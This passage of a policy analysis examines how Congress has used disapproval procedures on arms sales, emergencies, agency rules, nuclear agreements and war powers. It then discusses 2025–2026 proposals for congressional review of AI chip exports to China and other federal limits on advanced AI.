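Congress has made one serious attempt to block a president under INARA and one under section 216, too few to show how often such attempts succeed. Several other laws, some of them decades older, contain similar procedures. Members have tried to use those procedures hundreds of times but have almost never stopped a president who was determined to go ahead.

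| Decision | How Congress can object | Attempts | Presidential actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sales | Joint resolution, usually within 30 days (before 1986, a concurrent resolution) | 298 resolutions introduced since 1974 | None blocked, one postponed |
| National emergencies | Joint resolution at any time | Two against the border wall emergency passed both chambers in 2019, and Trump vetoed both | One emergency, over COVID-19, ended with Biden's signature in 2023 |
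| Agency rules | Joint resolution, usually within about 60 working days of Congress | At least 36 enacted from 1996 to mid-2025 | At least 36 rules, nearly all from a previous administration |
| Civil nuclear agreements | Joint resolution within 90 days | One pending, on Saudi Arabia | None through a disapproval |
| Military action | Concurrent or joint resolution | At least three passed both chambers from 2019 to 2026 | None |

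### Arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 1981, 1986 and 2019

Congress began reviewing arms sales in 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the president had to notify Congress of any sale worth $25 million or more, and Congress had 20 days to block it by concurrent resolution, which did not need his signature. Congress extended the period to 30 days in 1976. In February 1986, because of *Chadha*, it replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

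Under the current rules, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), Congress has 30 days to review a proposed sale to most countries and 15 days for NATO members and five close partners, including Israel and Japan. For most countries, the review covers sales of major weapons worth at least $14 million and other military goods worth at least $50 million. Days when Congress is in recess count toward the review period.

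Opponents of an arms sale have a better procedure in the Senate than opponents of sanctions relief do. If the Foreign Relations Committee has not acted on a disapproval resolution within ten days, a supporter can ask the full Senate to take it from the committee. Senators can then debate the resolution for at most ten hours and cannot amend it, so a simple majority can reach a final vote and win it. The House has no equivalent way to bypass its committee.

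A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* counts 298 resolutions of disapproval since 1974. That figure overstates how many sales Congress seriously contested, because members often introduce resolutions in batches. Senators introduced 61 on a single day in September 1976, and neither chamber passed any of them. Only one resolution became law. It concerned a 1985 sale to Jordan, which Reagan postponed until at least early 1986.

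Three sales to Saudi Arabia show how much the rule change mattered. In 1981, Reagan proposed to sell the kingdom AWACS radar surveillance planes, missiles and refueling aircraft. The House voted 301 to 111 against the sale. Under the old rule, a majority vote against it in the Senate would have blocked the sale, so Reagan made a series of written commitments to Congress. The Senate then rejected the disapproval resolution, 48 to 52. Congress later required the president to certify, before delivering the planes, that the commitments had been met.

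In April 1986, two months after the rule changed, Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia Sidewinder, Harpoon and Stinger missiles. Both chambers voted to disapprove the sale, the Senate by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution of disapproval on May 21, but told the Senate majority leader the same day that he would drop the Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. On June 5 the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the number needed, and the sale of the other missiles went ahead.

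Dropping the Stingers probably saved the rest of the sale, since one more Senate vote for the override would have sent it to a House that had opposed the sale by nearly six to one. This is the clearest case since 1983 of a disapproval resolution changing a president's decision. Reagan made the concession after about three quarters of the senators voting had opposed him, whereas five years earlier the prospect of a bare majority against him had been enough to get commitments.

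In 2019 Congress failed to block a group of arms sales. On May 24, Secretary of State Pompeo declared an emergency that allowed 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan to skip the review period. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 on June 20, and the House passed three of them in July. Trump vetoed the three, and the Senate failed to override him on July 29. The Congressional Research Service mentions no change to the sales in its account. Majorities in both chambers had voted against the president, as they did over Rusal, but this time the Senate's procedure allowed the resolutions to reach him.

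### Emergency waivers

The law on arms sales lets a president skip the waiting period if he states that an emergency requires an immediate sale "in the national security interests of the United States". He must send Congress a detailed justification. Congress can still pass a resolution of disapproval, but the administration does not have to wait for the vote.

Presidents used this power for a handful of countries before 2019 and have used it more often since. The Biden administration invoked it for ammunition and missile systems for Ukraine and for tank and artillery rounds for Israel. In March 2026, shortly after the war with Iran began, Secretary of State Rubio invoked it for Israel, the Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait within two weeks.

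Some of these were real emergencies, and a month's delay in sending air defenses to a country under missile attack would be hard to justify. But the president decides what counts as an emergency, so he can use the exception whenever he expects a difficult vote. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, judges in *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* that use of the waiver is becoming more common. Giroti (2025), in *Made in the U.S.A*, finds that congressional oversight of arms sales has steadily weakened since the 1980s.

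### Holds and sales that changed before a vote

Members of Congress have had more influence before the formal review starts. Since 1976, the executive branch has told the two foreign affairs committees about major sales in advance and in confidence. Under a system the State Department introduced in 2012, it does so 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Members can ask questions and place a hold on a sale that worries them. The State Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the department "generally will not formally notify" Congress of a sale while a hold is in place.

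A hold can therefore stop a sale that 66 senators could not stop through an override. It needs no vote, and it does not embarrass the buyer in public, which makes it easier for an administration to give way. But holds rest on custom, and the inspector general noted that the department may proceed despite one. An emergency declaration bypasses both holds and the formal review.

A planned sale of eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan failed in 2016 over funding. The sale survived its formal review in March, when senators rejected an attempt to bring a disapproval resolution to the floor. But members of Congress objected to letting Pakistan pay with American military aid, and in May the State Department said it had told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept the offer before it expired. The objectors did not need to override a veto because they were refusing money that only Congress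 can provide.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that strong opposition in Congress has affected the timing and contents of some sales and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. It is difficult to measure how often presidents were dissuaded, for the same reason that the small number of reports under section 216 proves little about deterrence. Even so, the record of formal votes understates what Congress has achieved.

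### The border wall and the tariffs

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can use emergency powers as soon as he declares an emergency. Congress can then try to end the emergency by joint resolution. The act requires committees and both chambers to act quickly, and the resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Opponents can force another vote every six months.

In February 2019, Trump declared an emergency so he could spend military construction money on a border wall, after Congress had refused him the amount he wanted. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate voted 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of an override. Both chambers passed a second resolution that September, and he vetoed that too. The emergency lasted until Biden ended it on his first day in office. Most Republicans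 supported the president even though the dispute was over Congress's own power to spend, where members' institutional interest is about as strong as it ever is.

Resolutions against tariffs got a little further under a president whose own party controlled Congress. In 2025, the Republican-majority Senate voted four times to end emergencies that Trump had used to impose tariffs: twice on Canada, once on Brazil and once on most of the world. None of the resolutions passed the House that year. House Republican leaders avoided a vote on Canada for months by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days under the act, so the deadline for a vote never arrived.

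That rule expired at the end of January 2026, and an attempt to renew it narrowly failed. On February 11 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. Nine days later, the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources*, after a year of votes in Congress had failed to end them. The importers who brought the case could sue because paying the tariffs had given them a concrete injury, which challengers of sanctions relief usually lack.

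Congress did end one emergency, the national emergency over COVID-19. Republicans introduced the resolution and the Biden White House opposed it, but Biden signed it in April 2023. It succeeded because he already planned to end the emergency about a month later.

### Agency rules after a change of president

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a rule made by a federal agency, such as a pollution limit or a banking regulation. On paper it is the strongest of the disapproval procedures. Thirty senators can petition to take a resolution out of committee, debate lasts ten hours at most, and a simple majority can pass it. Once a rule is cancelled, the agency can't issue a substantially similar one unless a new law allows it.

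Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel 20 rules through the end of 2024: one in 2001, 16 in 2017 and 2018, and three in 2021. It canceled another 16 in the first half of 2025. In each period, a new president had just taken over from the other party, and his own party controlled Congress. The act makes this possible by giving the next Congress a new chance to review rules issued in the last months of a term.

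The procedure works in those periods because the president who must sign the resolution is overturning a predecessor's rule. When Congress has used it against a sitting president's policies, the results have been similar to those for arms sales. Obama vetoed five of these resolutions and Biden vetoed 11, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes.

A review of sanctions relief rarely offers the same opportunity. A new president can usually restore sanctions that his predecessor lifted, as Trump did with Iran in 2018, without Congress's help. A resolution would help him only if it stopped later presidents from granting the same relief.

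### How Congress reviews nuclear agreements

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a formal agreement with another country before American companies can sell it nuclear reactors or fuel. The president must send each "123 agreement" to Congress. It takes effect after 90 days in which Congress is in session, unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval.

The act also requires Congress to approve some agreements, a rule that neither INARA nor section 216 has. The act lists nine conditions for nuclear cooperation agreements, such as international inspections and American consent before the partner enriches fuel that the United States supplied. If the president exempts a country from any of these conditions, its agreement can't take effect until Congress enacts a resolution approving it. India needed an exemption because it has nuclear weapons and would not open all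 its nuclear sites to inspectors. President George W. Bush had to get legislation through Congress in 2006 and again in 2008 before India's agreement could take effect.

Congress appears never to have stopped a 123 agreement by disapproving it, but it has affected several in other ways. In 1985 it approved an agreement with China but barred exports until the president certified that China met certain nonproliferation conditions. No president did so until 1998, partly because of sanctions imposed after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In 2008, Bush withdrew an agreement with Russia from congressional review after Russia invaded Georgia, and Obama resubmitted it two years later.

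The Chinese case shows why it helps Congress to be able to attach conditions. Reagan was willing to sign a resolution that approved his agreement but postponed its benefits, so opponents of immediate exports did not need the two-thirds majority required to override a veto. Section 216 fixes the wording of its resolutions, so Congress cannot add such conditions to them.

### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

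Trump surprised members of Congress in July 2026 by announcing a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia. It would last 30 years and provide for AP1000 reactors, a design sold by the American company Westinghouse, in a project worth tens of billions of dollars. Most criticism of the agreement has focused on two parts.

Uranium enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or, taken further, material for bombs. Under the nuclear deal, the United States and Saudi Arabia would spend two years studying whether an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia made commercial sense. ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that a further study could open the way to enriching uranium to 20 percent. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association pointed out that enriching to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons. Crown Prince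 Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would seek a bomb if Iran got one.

Most U.S. nuclear cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements, expect the partner to accept the Additional Protocol, which lets the International Atomic Energy Agency look for undeclared nuclear work. The proposed Saudi agreement has a narrower arrangement that covers only places where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that inspectors would have no access to undeclared sites, uranium mines or centrifuge workshops that hold no nuclear material.

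Opponents also expect the agreement to weaken limits on other countries. *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Krakoff, 2026), a Senate press release, explains that the Emirates gave up enrichment and accepted the Additional Protocol, but may renegotiate if a neighbor gets better terms. Iran would also probably refuse limits that Saudi Arabia had escaped.

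Rubio defended the agreement by arguing that Saudi Arabia could otherwise have turned to China or Russia, which might have asked for fewer safeguards. This is reasonable, but it would justify almost any concession to a buyer with other suppliers. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, took a middle position in Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026).

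None of the nine statutory conditions requires the Additional Protocol or a ban on enrichment. The administration could therefore submit the agreement without an exemption, and it will take effect unless Congress disapproves it. In a defense law for 2020, Congress restricted the submission of agreements with countries that lacked the Additional Protocol, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's analysis *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). This agreement reached Congress despite that restriction.

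### Ninety days, mostly during an election campaign

The Arab Gulf States Institute dates the formal submission to July 24, but most accounts put it in late August. Parks (2026), in *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress*, reported that the 90 days would begin when members returned from their summer recess. Democratic senators said on October 2 that they expected a vote by December 13, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13*. That date is 90 days after September 14, which fits a start after the recess.

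Starting the count after the summer recess is an advantage over the law on arms sales, but it helped less than it could have. Four House Democrats, including Brad Sherman, who had spoken in the 2015 INARA debate, introduced a disapproval resolution on September 16, just before members left to campaign. Senators Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the Senate version on October 15. The Atomic Energy Act gives a committee 45 days to consider such a resolution, so the Senate could not vote until the end of November. By then Congress had held no public hearings on the agreement, and some key documents were still classified.

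The review did make some information public. The administration published the agreement's text and acknowledged to Congress the Saudi crown prince's "concerning public statements" about nuclear weapons. Two side letters remain confidential. According to press accounts cited by the Arms Control Association, one may let Saudi Arabia choose foreign suppliers if their terms are better, which would weaken the commercial case for the agreement.

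Critics may also have pushed Trump into adding a condition. After the first objections in July, he insisted that the agreement would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have established relations with Israel. The White House says this was always his position. ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) reported that the condition still stood when he submitted the agreement. But the agreement's text does not mention it, so he can drop it at any time.

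On December 1, Merkley and Markey said they expected a vote within days. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) described the resolution as unlikely to pass both chambers, which Republicans control until January. The agreement's opponents include not only Democrats but also the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, which urged Congress to reject it. The sponsors said they wanted members on record. No result had been reported by December 5.

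The Arab Gulf States Institute expects the agreement to take effect later in December. If it does, the review will have ended about three weeks before Democrats take over both chambers. They could still pass restrictions, but Trump could veto those too. They would have a better chance if they attached conditions to a spending bill he needs, or held hearings that made Westinghouse and its lenders wary of the project.

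### The Iran war powers resolution

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 lets Congress order a president to withdraw forces from hostilities by passing a concurrent resolution, which doesn't need his signature. Since *Chadha*, most lawyers regard that clause as unenforceable. In June 2026 both chambers voted to tell Trump to end the war with Iran, the House early in the month and the Senate on June 23, by 50 votes to 48 (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*).

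The 2026 Iran resolution was probably a concurrent resolution. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) described it as symbolic and as the first of its kind to pass both chambers. A joint resolution would not have been the first, because Congress passed one against military action in Iran in 2020, which Trump vetoed.

If the resolution was concurrent, Trump did not have to veto it or otherwise respond. A joint resolution would at least have made him defend an unpopular war with a veto. The Senate voted during the ceasefire, and the fighting resumed within about two weeks. Arab News' *US Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war* (2026) reported that the Senate rejected another attempt on September 24 to halt the war.

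### The features that went with more influence

The number of votes needed to stop the president mattered most. Reagan gave written commitments in 1981, when a bare Senate majority could have defeated him, and Bush had to go to Congress twice for the agreement with India because it needed approval. But the approval rule covers only the conditions listed in the statute, and the Saudi agreement avoided it because Congress had never made the Additional Protocol one of the nine.

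A guaranteed Senate vote had a smaller effect. It helped get resolutions on arms sales and the border wall to Trump's desk in 2019, but he vetoed them without making concessions. A veto was riskier in 1986 because Congress was close to having the votes to override it. When the president's party is united, a vote that ends in a veto embarrasses him but gives him little reason to bargain.

Early notice seems to have given Congress more influence than a long review period. A hold on an arms sale comes before the president has announced the sale, so he can change or drop it without a public defeat. The Saudi agreement was already signed when it reached Congress, which held no public hearing on it during the 90 days of review. Congress also had more influence when the president needed it to provide money or pass later legislation, as with the Pakistani fighters.

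The waiting period for arms sales has been in place since 1974, but the secretary of state can now waive it by declaring an emergency in a signed statement. The secretary did this for four countries in March 2026.

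## Proposals for congressional review of AI chip exports

In December 2025, Representative Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed that Congress review sales of advanced AI chips to hostile countries as it reviews arms sales. His bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, is the closest Congress has come to applying a review period to AI. A year later, congressional leaders had agreed to include a version of it in the annual defense bill, but by then its main provision was a temporary ban on selling the most powerful chips.

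### Loosening the controls without a vote

Nvidia and AMD, two American companies, design most of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Chinese companies can't make enough comparable chips, so successive administrations tried to slow China's progress in AI by restricting chip exports.

Congress has delegated most of its power to control exports to the executive branch, currently through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department decides which chips need a license for which countries, and how strictly to judge the applications. It rejects nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial" but may approve many under "case-by-case review." It can move a chip from one category to the other by publishing a rule, without a vote in Congress.

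The Trump administration changed its policy on AI chip exports to China several times in 2025, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. In April it banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing limits, and a few months later it allowed them again. In December it announced it would permit sales of two much more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A Commerce Department rule moved both to case-by-case review in January 2026.

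The rule required exporters to attest that their Chinese customers screened users to keep the chips from China's military. Shipments of each chip to China could not exceed half of its American sales, and the Treasury would collect a 25 percent tariff. This generous limit would have let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

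David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, defended the sales. He argued that if American companies could not sell to China, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would take the market, and the United States would lose revenue and leverage. This is the main objection to any limit on chip exports, and it is partly persuasive, because Chinese companies had expressed demand for chips worth tens of billions of dollars. But it holds only if China would accept lasting dependence on American chips. The Chinese government told its companies not to buy the H20 and to pause orders for the H200. Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, said the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better".

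Independent analysts doubted that the safeguards would work. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that buyers could redirect the chips once the chips were in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought no policy could both allow such sales and protect American security, and he favored a complete ban.

### Mast's bill

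Mast introduced the bill as the administration was preparing to license the H200. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), he said it would give Congress oversight of chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales".

The original text of the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) covers sales to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It also covers sales to companies with headquarters or a parent company in those countries, wherever the chips are going. The bill applies to chips that are meant for data centers and exceed any of several technical limits. One limit is a score of 4,800 for total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Another is on memory bandwidth, which is how fast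 a chip can move data in and out of memory. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), the bill would cover any chip at least as capable as the H20.

At least 30 days before approving a license, the Commerce Department would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. It would have to identify the buyer and the number of chips, and certify three things:

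- Enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer does not and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities of a country of concern.
- The sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
- The sale will not reduce the American lead in total computing power over the buyer's country.

The first certification would be hard to make truthfully for a large Chinese technology company. The Defense Department, for example, lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. But a Commerce Department official would sign the certification, so the president could distance himself from it, as Trump did when a Treasury official signed the Rusal notice.

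Congress could block the license by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* described this as giving Congress "ultimate control", but the president could veto the resolution. The bill adds no time for an override, so both chambers might have only about eight days to pass the resolution and override a veto, as under the Graham bill. Congress could still override the veto later, but by then the chips might be in China.

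In other respects the bill is stronger than section 216. It uses the Senate procedure for arms sales, so a simple majority could force a final vote. It applies to every license for a covered chip, so officials could not avoid review by calling a license routine. It forbids general licenses, which the Treasury had used to give Rusal sanctions relief long before the delisting. It has no emergency exception. Khawam defends this omission by arguing that no plausible emergency would require rushing AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

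A president could still avoid the review by raising the technical limits and allowing sales of newly exempt chips without notifying Congress. Eighteen months after the administration gives Congress a required strategy on chip exports, the Commerce Department could change the limits with the approval of an interagency committee, whose member agencies work for the president. Congress would get no review period for the change.

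### Whether 30 days is too long or too short

The notices would add delay and uncertainty to each sale for chipmakers, but a month is short compared with the delays that the January rule's conditions and Beijing's hesitation had already caused. The bill's transitional provisions would be more disruptive, because they would cancel every existing license for covered chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration submitted its strategy. The administration could shorten the freeze by finishing the strategy quickly.

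Thirty days may be too short for Congress to review a sale. Few members or their staff can judge whether a particular shipment would help China's military. The bill would help by giving them the department's underlying analyses and, where the Director of National Intelligence disagrees, an alternative assessment. But if many Chinese companies applied at once, Congress would still have to choose which sales to contest, and a resolution against one sale would leave the department free to propose another.

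Members of Congress can place holds on arms sales during an informal stage before the formal notice. The bill does not create such a stage for chip exports. Khawam thinks writing one into law would be a mistake, because the arms sales practice depends on both branches wanting it to work. They may not both want that here, since the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes the policy behind it.

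He also values the formal notice because it brings decisions into public view. The bill would make decisions less public than he suggests, because only two committees would receive the application and it does not require anyone to publish it.

### From a review to a ban

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The approved version added a second tier of "restricted" chips that the Commerce Department could not license for countries of concern. This tier included chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. It also included less powerful chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, to stop companies from designing new products just below the limit. The H200 and other older chips stayed under the congressional review period of 30 days, or 60 in summer.

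The Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), followed on April 30. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more senators from each party. It kept the ban, the certifications and the waiting period but dropped the joint resolution of disapproval.

In June, Mast offered another version as an amendment to the House defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026) restored the joint resolution but not the expedited procedure. It also limited the licensing details in a resolution to the chips, their quantity and the buyer, presumably to protect business secrets. The accounts contain no record of a vote on it.

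The June text and the Senate text differ less than they seem to. Congress can always pass a joint resolution against an export, so a clause providing for one adds little unless it also limits debate. Neither text limits debate, so 41 senators could prevent a vote under either one. Both would still give Congress advance notice, signed certifications and a month to object.

The ban gives Congress much more power over the chips it covers. The president would need a new law before he could approve a Blackwell sale, so opponents would not need two thirds of both chambers to stop him. Khawam worries that a ban can outlast the reasons for it, since repealing it takes a new law. He would prefer that Congress review sales of the top chips too, with informal holds and no emergency exception, so that the administration could quietly withdraw a sale that Congress disliked. This would work only if the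 administration cared about Congress's objections, and he concedes that the drafters probably could not assume that it would.

### Rival bills

| Bill | Trigger | Waiting time | Vote in Congress | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mast's bill (December 2025) | Each license for a covered chip | 30 days | Disapproval, with an expedited Senate procedure | Chips not meant for data centers |
| Senate version (April 2026) | The same, with a ban on the top chips | 30 days, or 60 in summer | None provided for | Chips not meant for data centers; ordinary processors |
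| Mast's amendment (June 2026) | The same as the Senate version | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Disapproval, without an expedited procedure | The same as the Senate version |
| H.R. 5022 (August 2025) | Each shipment of advanced AI chips to China | Until Congress approves | Approval | Humanitarian uses, U.S. embassies and consulates, chips already exported |
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Each license for an advanced chip | None | None | Sales allowed if American customers had priority |

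H.R. 5022, by the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, is the only one of the proposals that would require Congress to approve exports. According to Congress.wiki, a shipment would need both a security review by the Commerce Department and a joint resolution allowing it. Unless the Senate limited debate, 41 senators could block any sale. Passing a law for each shipment would be as unworkable as voting on thousands of deportation cases was in the 1940s, so the bill would in practice be a ban.

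The GAIN AI Act would have given Congress no role in individual licensing decisions. According to Mondaq, the version in the Senate's 2025 defense bill would have required chipmakers seeking export licenses to certify that American customers had priority. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) also said that American policy should be to deny licenses for the most powerful chips. The Senate passed the defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act from the final law after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

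### The lobbying over the bill

The bill's supporters came from both parties. FDD Action (2026) endorsed it partly on the grounds that American companies should not have to wait for chips behind customers in hostile countries. In a statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat and Senate sponsor, called selling advanced chips to China "a sure way to lose that lead" in technology. Some AI developers also favored restrictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". AI developers also have a commercial interest in restrictions, because they compete with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips.

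Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. The constitutional argument is weak because chip exports, like sanctions, fall under Congress's power over foreign commerce. Congress had also reversed a relaxation of export controls before. In the defense law for 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, after concerns about technology reaching China.

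In the days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill in similar words, and two of them made the same typo. The publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm but did not identify who had paid for the campaign. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the bill, and Mast accused the company of using "paid minions". Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the campaign.

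The bill would let Congress block licenses but not grant them, so several of the posts were wrong to warn that it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. A stronger objection is that members would judge licenses by party or by which company had lobbied them. But chip licensing was already political. The administration had treated the controls as a bargaining point with China, and Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over them while he met President Xi Jinping in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A ban based on technical limits leaves less room for favoritism than either the January rule or a review of each sale.

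### Into the defense bill

Senator Jim Banks announced on July 14 that the Senate's 2027 defense bill would include his measure. The summary in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes an 18-month ban. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale would not reduce American supply or give unauthorized users remote access. The summary does not mention a joint resolution of disapproval.

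Banks presented the ban as an extension of Trump's policy, since the administration had not allowed sales of the most advanced chips. That made the ban easier for the White House to accept, because Trump would not have to reverse any current decision. But he would no longer be free to change his mind, as he had over the H20 and the H200.

The Senate bill was also to include two related measures, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. China objected to all three, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

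Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged Congress to drop them in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), arguing that they would harm the American chip industry. A week later, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accused Washington of protecting loopholes that China could exploit.

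Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last important holdout. He endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

That day Scott's committee questioned Huang about export controls. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, a problem that reviewing licenses does not address. Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his GAIN AI Act the year before, and asked why Huang now claimed to support it. Nvidia also had less to lose than a year earlier, because it had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Less advanced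 chips had still earned it $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

By December 5, neither chamber had voted on the final defense bill, and its sponsors had not released the text. Faisal reported that the bill would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Those 30 days would be much more useful if the final text restored the expedited procedure from Mast's first draft.

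The ban does not depend on that procedure, but it is temporary. If it takes effect in December 2026 and lasts 18 months, it will expire around June 2028, while Trump is still president. Congress would then need his signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, to extend it.

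## What a review period would do to a president who wants to relax AI limits

A review period can protect only a limit that is in law, and as of December 2026 Congress has written very few limits on advanced AI. The proposed ban on selling the most powerful chips to China would be the most important, but it has not passed. The federal limits that Congress did not write are rules, letters and requests from the executive branch, which can withdraw them without a vote in Congress.

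The Trump administration has already dropped one limit on AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a developer gets from training and needs to run a model. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, adds that the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule.

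The main federal check on new models is an executive order of June 2, 2026. It created a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covers. A president could end this arrangement by no longer asking for access. He could not relax the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, because they are state laws.

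Members of Congress have proposed stronger limits, but none has become law. The most sweeping is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

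| Limit | Status in December 2026 | How a president could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip exports | In force by Commerce Department rule | Issue a new rule or approve licenses |
| Ban on selling top chips to China | In the unpassed defense bill | Sign a new law, or wait for the ban to expire |
| Government access to models before release | Voluntary | Stop asking |
| Mandatory testing of large models (Hawley-Blumenthal bill) | Proposed | Narrow the definition, if Congress approves |
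| Emergency orders against dangerous models (FRONTIER Act) | Proposed | Rescind an order or let it expire |
| Shutdown orders after an incident (AI Kill Switch Act) | Proposed | Issue none, or narrow the definitions by rule |
| Moratorium on AI data centers | Proposed | Sign a new law |
| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed | Sign a new law |
| Pause on advanced AI | Proposed | Have the new agency adopt lenient rules |

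A review clause would add little to the bans, because a president could not lift them without Congress. It would matter more for limits that officials can loosen on their own, such as the chip rules or the proposed pause.

### The president's choice as a formula

Suppose Congress puts one of those limits into law with a review period and a disapproval rule. A president who wants to relax the limit has to decide whether it is worth the trouble. As an illustration, he goes ahead if

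B > D + V + (q × L)

Here B is the benefit the president expects from relaxing the limit, D is his loss from the delay, and V is his loss from disclosure and recorded votes. The variable q is the chance that Congress enacts a disapproval, and L is what he loses if it does. L is larger than B because he gives up the benefit and also suffers a public defeat.

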